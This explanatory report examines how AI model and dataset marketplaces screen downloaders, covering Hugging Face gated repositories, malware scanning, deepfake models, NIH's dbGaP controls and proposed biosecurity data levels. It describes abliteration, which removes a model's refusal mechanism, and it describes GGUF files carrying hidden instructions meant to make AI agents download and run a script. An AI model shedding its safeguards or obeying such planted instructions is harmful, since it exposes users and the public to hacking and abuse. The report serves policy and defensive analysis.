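# Customer Screening and End-Use Controls for AI Model and Dataset Marketplaces

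## What are model and dataset marketplaces, and what would screening their customers involve?

A model marketplace is an online platform that distributes AI models and datasets made by other people, usually for free but sometimes for a fee. On Hugging Face, the largest, a developer uploads a file and writes a page describing it, and anyone who finds the page can usually download a copy. Customer screening would require the platform to check visitors before giving them the file. The idea comes from industries where sellers already check their buyers, such as banking, arms exports and chemical supply. How well it would work for model marketplaces depends on what a platform can learn about a stranger, and on how useful that information is once the stranger has the file.

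*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats uploading by third parties as the defining feature of a model marketplace. GitHub, a general site for sharing software, therefore counts because people also host models there. Midjourney, an image generator, does not count because its users can query the company's models but cannot easily add their own.

### What people download

Most of the traffic consists of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model combines its weights with an architecture, the fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that uses them. Anyone who has both can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

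Many of the files on offer are derivatives, meaning models made by changing another model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Other derivatives mainly change how the model is stored. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits, so that a large model fits on a cheaper machine but loses some accuracy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces these relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds sprawling family trees. Licences within them tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft terms require later versions to stay open). The conditions a developer attaches to a model therefore don't reliably indicate the conditions on its descendants.

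A layer of intermediaries now does this repackaging. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. In the final year, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads of models less than a year old, with 16.4% against 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A check on the original developer's page would miss everyone who downloads a repackaged copy.

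Adapters are even smaller. An adapter is an add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without replacing its weights, and the most common technique for making one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of a model uses a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096). The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For this layer, the adapter's maker needs to share only the two thin tables, which hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The adapter is useless without the base model, but the base model is often free to download too.

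According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025), making a LoRA that imitates a particular person requires only about 20 images, 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Hawkins counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants, most of them on the image-model site Civitai.

The remaining goods are datasets, the collections of text, images or measurements on which developers train models. They matter to screening because training a harmless model on some datasets can make it harmful. In 2022 the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on a published dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a gathering place for the far right. He called the result GPT-4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face. A person who downloads a model may also get pieces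 of its training data. GPT-J, for example, has memorised at least 1% of the data it was trained on, according to research that Gorwa and Veale cite.

### A copy or a connection

Visitors to the GPT-4chan page could download the model and run it on their own machines, or type into a "playground" on the page while the model ran on Hugging Face's servers. Most questions about control depend on this difference. In the second arrangement, called hosted access, the provider sees each request, can refuse it, and can close the account of someone who misuses the model. Once someone has downloaded the model, the provider cannot see how they use it or shut it off.

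Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested leaving the model online with more disclaimers and without the playground and one-click deployment feature. That would have kept casual visitors away but left the model available to people skilled enough to run it themselves, who are better able to do damage with it. Staff later blocked access altogether. Meanwhile, Kilcher had run a chatbot built on the model on 4chan, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he shut it off.

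The same company often offers both arrangements. Hugging Face rents out computing hardware by the hour to paying customers with accounts, who use it to run models. Ordinary downloads require neither an account nor payment, and some are automated. Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its software testing. They had to filter out such traffic to make the download counts meaningful.

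### Kinds of marketplace

Open hubs accept models and datasets of all kinds. Hugging Face is the main one in the West, and ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, plays a similar role in China. In August 2023, Hugging Face hosted some 300,000 models. Three years later, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reported more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, with more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies. This scale limits how hubs can screen their users. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each existing user, one pass would take about 3 million hours, or 1,500 working years.

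Hugging Face's pending sale to Nvidia bears on who would do the screening. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker, announced on 3 September 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune (2026). The Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). On 4 December the deal was still awaiting regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and discussed improving its safety and model evaluation, but the announcement contains no plan to check users.

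Some communities specialize in image models. Members of Civitai, PixAI and the Hong Kong site Tensor.art trade fine-tuned versions of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, along with prompts and tips. Most users are amateurs.

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run catalogues of models from many developers. A customer typically runs the chosen model on the provider's machines, under an account with billing details. This is closer to hosted access than to a download, though some of the models are also free to download elsewhere. Commercial data brokers sell datasets under paid contracts, so they usually know at least the buyer's company name, which is more than open hubs have for most of their visitors.

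Some platforms have nobody to screen customers. Of the eleven marketplaces Gorwa and Veale listed in November 2023, nine had a base in the United States. One of the other two, Shoggoth Systems, was a peer-to-peer network with no content policy and no identifiable jurisdiction.

### The harms in view

Proposals to screen customers aim mainly to prevent four harms. The first is cyberattacks, where a model helps someone write or deploy hacking tools. The second is the making of biological weapons, for which specialised biological models and datasets cause more concern than general chatbots. The third, sexual imagery of real people and of children, is the best documented on the marketplaces themselves. The deepfake variants that Hawkins counted had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of those variants, 96% targeted women, and many signalled an intent to produce intimate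 images without consent. The fourth is use by foreign armed forces and intelligence services. Each harm involves a different sort of customer, so a check that might stop a foreign military laboratory would do little to stop an anonymous teenager with 20 photographs of a classmate.

### What a customer check consists of

Banks have the most developed customer screening practice, known as know-your-customer (KYC). In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sets the rules, which cover banks, credit unions, mutual funds and brokers but not AI marketplaces. According to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, a bank must identify its customers and verify their identities, understand the nature and purpose of the relationship to build a risk profile, and monitor the account and report suspicious transactions.

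The bank first collects a customer's name, date of birth, address and government identification number. It then verifies these details against a document such as a passport or by other means, for example by comparing them with outside sources. Because a criminal can hide behind a company, the bank must also identify each person who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, directly or through other firms, and one person who controls it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) gives the example of Betty, who owns 20% of a customer through one company and 16⅔% through another. The bank must identify her because her combined stake is 36⅔%, although neither holding alone reaches 25%.

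Even here, the bank need not investigate the ownership structure independently. It may rely on what the company's representative reports unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the information. FinCEN forbids companies to name straw men, people who lend their names to hide the real owner, but the customer is responsible for naming the right person.

The bank next judges risk by asking what the account is for and what activity to expect, and it watches riskier customers more closely. It then monitors whether the customer's behaviour matches that expectation and reports suspicious cases to the authorities. Monitoring and reporting depend on a lasting relationship. A bank sees every payment through an account for years, whereas a marketplace that hands over a file sees only one transaction, when it knows least about the customer.

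The word "screening" also covers three separate findings: identity, legitimacy and intent. If a woman asks for a model trained on virus data, her passport can establish her identity. A call to her university can establish legitimacy by confirming that she works in a virology laboratory and has an ordinary reason to want the model. Neither check establishes what she intends to do with it, and no document could. Conversely, a hobbyist who refuses to give a name may have harmless plans but would fail the identity check and any later check that depends on it. Banks mostly infer intent from customers' conduct, which requires monitoring.

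### End users and end uses

Export control law makes a similar distinction. An end-user control depends on who the buyer is, and an end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues both, and its *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* gives examples of each. The Entity List is an end-user control. It lists people, organisations and addresses that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that might not otherwise require one. The rule on chemical and biological weapons is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the regulations to any country if it knows the item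 will be used to make or maintain such weapons.

Software can check names against a list at scale if customers give their real names, but end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. Tongele, Johnson and colleagues explain in *EAR Part 744*, a BIS slide presentation, that these controls apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, or when BIS has given notice of one. A marketplace that asks its visitors nothing will rarely have that knowledge. US law also generally leaves software and technology that are already public outside export control, which limits how far either kind of rule applies to open downloads.

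Both kinds of rule are vulnerable to diversion, in which an approved recipient passes the item to someone the seller would have refused. Diverting machine parts means shipping them and giving them up, but the recipient of a model file can send copies to any number of people and still keep it.

### Three moments of control

Control is possible before release, at the point of download and after download. Before release, the developer can keep the weights private and offer only hosted access, remove hazardous material from the training data, or publish. A government could require a licence at this stage. However, these decisions are spread across many kinds of developers in different countries. Longpre and colleagues studied downloads, in the year to August 2025, of models less than a year old. They attribute 33.8% to models from individuals with no affiliation, 23.8% to international or online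 groups, 17.1% to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones. A rule that bound only American companies would not cover most of these downloads.

The marketplace controls the download. It can use a gated repository, a page whose files open only after the visitor gives information, accepts terms or is approved. Customer screening in the strict sense and checking names against a sanctions list both belong at this stage. The marketplace checks each visitor once, and the check covers only the copy on that page.

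After someone downloads a file, a marketplace can delete its own copy and close accounts, and a developer or prosecutor can pursue a person who breaks a licence or a law. The downloaded file will keep working. Delangue first intervened over GPT-4chan three days after the model went online, and the later block had no effect on copies that visitors had already downloaded.

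## What do marketplaces check today?

Most people who download a model from Hugging Face answer no questions first. When there are questions, the model's author asks them through a form that Hugging Face provides. The company's staff deal mainly with uploads, and have often acted only after an outsider complained.

### How a gated repository works

A new model on Hugging Face is open to everyone by default. *Gated models*, the company's instructions for authors and users, explains that an author can restrict access by turning on access requests in the model's settings. Visitors who want the files then need a Hugging Face account and have to click a button agreeing to share their username and email address with the author.

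By default, approval is automatic and the files open as soon as a user clicks to request access, so the author learns who asked but turns nobody away. To choose who gets access, the author must switch to manual approval, which holds new requests in a list until the author accepts or rejects them.

Authors can add their own questions. Visitors may have to type a line of text, tick a box, enter a date, choose a country or pick from a menu. In the sample form, the visitor enters a company and a country, gives "Research", "Education" or "Other" as the purpose, and ticks a box promising non-commercial use.

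Hugging Face checks very little about its visitors. Logging in shows that a visitor controls an account, but the account can carry any name. Visitors enter their own company, country and purpose. In bank screening terms, these are claims about identity, legitimacy and intent, and the author is left to check them but doesn't have to. Software tests only the visitor's location, so that an author whose licence forbids distribution in the European Union can block visitors from there. It judges location by IP address, which a visitor can disguise with a virtual private network.

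An author can vet users more thoroughly by running checks outside the platform. When Meta first released Llama 2, an open-weight language model, users had to apply on a Meta website. With this approach, the author asks for the applicant's Hugging Face username, vets the applicant by any method, and has a script approve that username on the platform. Some authors use the same arrangement to charge for access. It could also include a bank-style identity check, but the author would have to pay for it, and few people who give models away have a reason to.

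Access always goes to individuals rather than organisations, so everyone in a laboratory who wants to use a gated model must apply separately. This gives the model's author a contact for each applicant, but approval then depends on personal circumstances that can change. A researcher approved because of a university post keeps access after leaving the university until the author notices and withdraws it.

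Authors can withdraw access at any time, even after automatic approval, or require a user to submit a new request. Either step stops further downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. Authors can also download a record of every request, with the username, profile name, email address, and the times of the request and the decision. They can use it to contact users if a problem arises later, but it does not show what users did with the files.

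### Refusals in practice

On Hugging Face, an author who rejects an access request can give a reason of up to 200 characters but doesn't have to. The rejected user can't ask again, so people whom Meta has turned down appeal publicly on the discussion pages of SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, Meta's models for picking out objects in images.

liangzi001, in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, described a 3D-modelling project in China, complained of a rejection "without a stated reason" and promised not to use the model for surveillance or military purposes. hallowheart, in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, named the Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university, and wanted the model for non-commercial research on robots that handle objects. landrock0720, in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, an independent researcher labelling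 images of industrial materials, asked for a person to look at the case.

These posts come only from disappointed applicants, and they don't show Meta's criteria. If Meta does screen by country or employer, the rule mainly stops people who answer honestly. The Harbin applicant named the university, but someone determined to get the model could have left it out or picked another country from the menu.

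Meta's employees decide who can access its Llama models on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face stays out of the decision, according to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*. The user there had permission from Meta's own site but not on Hugging Face. In another thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had heard nothing about several Llama models, and another forum member suggested finding an ungated copy.

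### How much of the traffic is gated

Longpre and colleagues measured the share of downloads that go to gated models, not the share of models that are gated. Their sample was the 200 most-downloaded models in each week, 2,875 models in total, which account for about half of all downloads. Gated models received 0.0% of these downloads up to 2022 and about 3.6% in 2025. The 2025 figure is made up of 2.4% for models whose users only had to accept conditions, down from 3.3% in 2024, and 1.2% for models whose users also had to share information.

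These percentages describe popular models such as Meta's Llama series, so a gate on an obscure but dangerous model would barely affect them. They do show that current practice is far from universal screening, because about 96% of the downloads in 2025 involved no gate.

Some other catalogues depend on Hugging Face's gates. According to Hugging Face's guide to the Dell Enterprise Hub, companies that install models through the service now fetch the weights from Hugging Face when the software starts. For a gated model, they must supply a token, a password-like code tied to a Hugging Face account with access to that model. Large cloud catalogues hold billing details that show who is paying but not what the model is for. Civitai's best-documented restriction is on uploads. Under pressure from payment companies, the site banned models that imitate real people.

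### Scanning uploads for malware

Hugging Face automatically scans for files that attack the people who download them. It began scanning in November 2021 and started verifying the profiles of large companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository*. This verification covers uploaders, not downloaders. Impostors had opened accounts in the names of Facebook, Visa and SpaceX. A model falsely labeled as coming from the genetic-testing company 23andMe had thousands of downloads before anyone noticed that it contained code for stealing passwords to Amazon cloud accounts. Hugging Face deleted it after a warning. The company has since added a scanner from the security firm Protect AI, and users can see the results before they download.

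Scanners can miss malicious models. Many model files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when someone opens the file. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, security researchers found two malicious models whose maker had compressed the pickle with 7z instead of the usual ZIP. Two scanners found no problem, and a third apparently failed to recognise the file as a pickle.

In November 2026 Malspark found five repositories with malicious files in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of the files was still available from Ollama, a program with its own model library, where it had 173 downloads.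 Cornelißen identified the file without downloading it by matching its SHA-256 value, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Platforms that shared lists of these fingerprints could block exact copies of known bad files, but changing a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint.

### A model as content and as a tool

A deepfake model or a hacking assistant usually contains no malicious code, so a malware scan won't flag it. Moderators have to judge what people might do with it. Gorwa and Veale argue that this is harder than moderating a social network, because a model is both content and an open-ended tool.

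A model is content to the extent that users can extract the material it was trained on. If a simple prompt makes a language model recite an illegal text, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the text, which few people would excuse. Gorwa and Veale find it harder to decide whether a model is content in cases of what they call semantic reconstruction, where the output never existed in that form. Examples are a biography assembled from scattered facts or a real person's voice speaking new words. Some laws already extend to such cases. British law on indecent images of children covers data that someone could convert into a realistic fake photograph, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could fall under it in some conditions.

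People can use a model for purposes its maker never considered. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a moderator could act on the model's intended use, on misuse the platform already knows about, or on misuse that the model's capabilities make likely. They compare these grounds to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest to judge, since the moderator can often tell it from the model's title and description. Judging likely misuse takes expertise in what the model can do, and finding actual misuse requires monitoring what happens outside the platform.

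Gorwa and Veale's discussion of licence enforcement includes a case that shows how uneven the results can be. Hugging Face removed models that sang in the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, but left up models of Joe Biden that did much the same thing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A licence, the terms that come with a model, can give a platform grounds to act against one upload without a general rule on imitating politicians, but the outcome may look arbitrary to outsiders.

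### The content policy and the people who report

Hugging Face adopted a content policy after the GPT-4chan affair. *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as the policy's central idea, both in what users see and in how content on the platform represents real people. According to the text in *Hugging Face Content Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, uploaders may not post sexual content "created without explicit consent" or any sexual content involving minors. Before uploading, they must take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their work to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Staff can remove uploads and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas quotes the company as promising "immediate action" on clear violations.

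Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face by choosing a reason and writing an explanation. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, this opens a public discussion, so a woman who finds a model of her own face would have to either report it publicly or email the company's safety address.

After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When Transformer asked about the models for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules and invited people to report it. She did not say whether the company was looking for such models itself when asked.

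A ban on one site can move models to another, but the number of sites that matter may be small. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, including Wan 2.x, whose variants people get largely from a few platforms such as Civitai. If those platforms enforced the same rule, uploaders would have fewer convenient places to go.

### Tools that run on Hugging Face's own machines

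Hugging Face also runs models for visitors through Spaces, small web applications that anyone can build and others can use in a browser. This is hosted access, where a provider is best placed to refuse requests. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined how often requests are refused.

On 25 June 2026, researchers collected the most-liked Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. A language model then read the source code of those that produced images or video, looking for safeguards. Only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. This method would miss safeguards outside a Space's code, and the language model may have misread some of the code. A direct test also suggested that safeguards are often missing. The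 researchers gave the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each, in six plain words, to make the person topless. Seven of the nine complied. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of an image, and logged a week of prompts. Of 1,081 distinct submissions, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture (about 60% of all submissions), and 95% of the people targeted were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. A language model classified the submissions, and researchers checked a subset by hand. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because nothing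 in their Spaces advertised sexual content. But the figure is weak evidence about other kinds of Space, because people whom ChatGPT has refused may turn to open image editors. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a French service for reporting illegal online content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Delangue how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces before they went public and how many it had removed. According to her letter, the company had reportedly told the magazine WIRED that it acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing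 tools had adopted and was working on it, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

That claim is understandable, since each Space runs code that its own author wrote, and Hugging Face would have to fit a filter around all of it. But Hugging Face could require every image-editing Space to check its outputs, as some authors already do with a ready-made component that comes with Stable Diffusion. It could also test the applications instead of the requests. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that does this, according to the project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). The prototype automatically identifies Spaces that can produce intimate images without consent. Testing an application once is much less work than inspecting every request, though the tests would need repeating because an author could change the code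 afterwards.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Moderators of downloadable models have no user requests to inspect, only the model file and its description. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported for Transformer, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised that their safeguards had been removed. The tags include "uncensored" and "abliterated". Abliteration builds on 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a language model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more likely to answer, and developers have built tools that remove it from other people's models.

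Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether it covers an abliterated model, one edited to suppress refusals, depends on how "designed" is interpreted, because the same edit makes the model more open about medicine and sex as well as hacking. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, says abliteration turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but considers that different from offering the results to everyone. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions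 complied with every harmful request.

In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". It was judging the model by intended use, the easiest of Gorwa and Veale's grounds to apply, and an uploader can avoid this test by choosing a blander name. Hugging Face did not apply the test consistently. Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative still on the site in November. Its page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

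The uploader of the deleted model still offers another abliterated GLM-5.3, and visitors must accept conditions to open its files. On Hugging Face, the uploader sets those conditions and decides whom to refuse. Z.ai, which trained the original model, has no part in the decision.

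## How is access to sensitive datasets and biological models restricted?

On Hugging Face, the uploader of a gated model can give access to anyone who clicks a button. Some holders of medical and biological data require far more. A well-developed example is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses it to share genetic and health data from research volunteers. An applicant needs a senior post, an employer's signature and a specific project, and approval lasts one year.

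### Applying for human genetic data

Applicants for dbGaP datasets must be permanent employees at about the level of a professor, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. They must supervise laboratory staff and be responsible for how those staff handle the data. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows can work with the data on a supervisor's project but can't request it. The applicant names the datasets and describes the planned research in one or two paragraphs.

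The request then goes to the institution's signing official, who can legally bind the institution. The official's signature makes the institution a party to the agreement, so NIH can hold both the institution and the researcher responsible.

An NIH data access committee decides each request by comparing the planned research with the limits on the dataset, which reflect what the volunteers agreed to. If volunteers gave their data only for cancer research, for example, the committee should refuse someone who wants to study intelligence. It can ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if it fears the research could stigmatize or otherwise harm a group of people. Some common reasons for rejection are administrative, such as a signing official giving a personal Gmail address.

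In bank-screening terms, the employer's signature is evidence of the applicant's identity and legitimacy. The committee also tries to judge intent, but relies mainly on what the applicant has written.

Under NIH's user agreement, researchers may use the data only for the project they described. They may not sell it, try to identify volunteers, or pass it to anyone outside the approved project without written permission. Collaborators at other institutions must apply separately. NIH publishes each lead researcher's name, institution and project, so outsiders may notice suspicious uses. Researchers must report a leak within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days.

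A dbGaP researcher who changes employer must close the project and apply again through the new employer. Hugging Face's gates have no such rule. When a project ends, dbGaP researchers must destroy all copies of the data except an encrypted minimum kept to meet record-keeping rules or support published results. NIH relies on them to confirm that they have done so.

The main penalty is loss of access. NIH can cut off access to all its controlled genomic datasets, and repeated violations can bring unspecified "further compliance measures" against the institution. Losing access is a stronger deterrent for people who will need more data later than for someone who already has the only file they wanted.

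### When an approved user misleads

These controls failed in a case that became widely known in January 2026. According to The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026), an American professor obtained data from two studies of children's brains, and he and his collaborators used it to make claims about race and intelligence. NIH had opened the two datasets to outside researchers in 2018 and 2020. Derrington notes in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* that the group analysed the data on home computers.

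One of the two studies was the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. According to its *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, the person who obtained the data gave misleading information in the application. The data contained no names, addresses or birthdays. Checking the applicant's identity would not have helped, because a professor with a genuine post can still give a false account of the research.

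The same investigation found at least 63 cases in which NIH's genomic data had gone to researchers improperly, according to a summary by Medical Brief, a health news site. In one, a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. A call to the university might have exposed the lie. The count of 63 is a poor guide to how often the checks fail, because it excludes undetected misuse and the number of approvals isn't given.

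The ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* says that NIH has since removed the offender's access and barred future applications. Applicants for ABCD data must now complete training, work at an approved institution and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. These rules should stop known offenders, but a first-time offender with a university post could still pass. The ban came after the data had left NIH's control, and the Times reported that people were still using the data to promote an ideology.

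The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NIH monitor approved researchers' compliance proactively instead of waiting for reports. An NIH notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites the recommendation.

NIH has also tightened its computer security rules and now requires users to protect controlled data under NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for sensitive information held outside government systems. Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, learned of the requirement in spring 2025 when he went to download ABCD data for a new project. Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, reports that researchers have turned to workarounds. The standard addresses the use of home computers, as in the race science case, but not misleading applications for access.

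### Refusing recipients by country

Since 4 April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) cites an executive order and a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, as the basis for the ban. The rule is meant to keep sensitive personal data about Americans, and data related to the US government, away from "countries of concern" and "covered persons". It lists the types of data it protects and sets a threshold for each.

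This is an end-user control, which NIH can apply with little effort when applicants tell the truth about where they work. It can fail when they lie, as the researcher in China did by inventing an American affiliation. An open marketplace would have more trouble applying it because it rarely knows a visitor's employer.

### Identified users without a committee

GISAID, a database of virus sequences that began with influenza, has a lighter system. Users must register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, according to *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. GISAID therefore has a name and a probable employer for each user. Registration is quicker than committee review and better suited to an epidemic, when laboratories need new sequences within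 days. But an email address doesn't show what its owner will do with the data, and people without an institution may not have a suitable one.

### Sorting virus data by danger

NIH restricts human genetic data to protect the people it describes. Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict certain virus data because of what AI models could learn from it. In early 2026, a group that included researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes the levels in detail.

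| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities and hardware security keys |
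| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Users screened in advance, inside the same kind of environment with further checks |

The levels depend largely on whether the data links a virus's genes to its behaviour. The genetic sequence of a virus that infects humans would normally fall into level 1. A table showing how each mutation affects the virus's ability to escape antibodies would fall into level 3 or 4. The levels are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels that laboratories use.

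The case for the levels is based on experiments in which developers left virus data out of training. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, an open-weight model, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, excluding the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. It was poor at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans.

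Other researchers then restored some of the missing data by fine-tuning Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, and the model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that filtering the training data is not a sufficient safeguard. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom took part in the experiment, treat the result as a reason to control the data, since a developer's filter protects little if anyone can download what it removed. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it".

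If restricting access to sensitive data works, it could make open models safer to publish, because people who downloaded them would lack the data needed to make them dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that producing biological data takes money and expertise, while computing and coding skills are easier to get. Laboratories that generate the data might therefore be easier to regulate than people who train models.

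The proposal has a large gap, though, because it covers only newly created data and would leave already public sequences public. Its value therefore depends on whether models will learn much more from future data than they can from existing data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave will matter most, but they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough that way, the levels would need revision. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, considers it an open question whether controlling data about human pathogens would be enough or controls would have to cover broader biological data.

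Closing datasets also has a drawback for safety. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders find it harder to judge what a model can do when its training data is secret.

### Bringing the researcher to the data

For levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to work in trusted research environments. The data stays on a protected system, researchers send their code to it, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records in England. This is a form of hosted access for datasets, so approved users have no data file to pass on.

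AI models complicate restrictions on data access because they can memorise parts of their training data. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of that data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. Existing secure environments handle statistical analysis well but are unproven for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues expect supporting such training to be expensive and want Congress to fund a shared platform.

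They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants, whereas the main US biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that accept NIH money. The board would set deadlines for decisions, and researchers could appeal. The deadlines and appeals respond to complaints about NIH's committees, which can take months to consider a request for genetic data. Their refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal.

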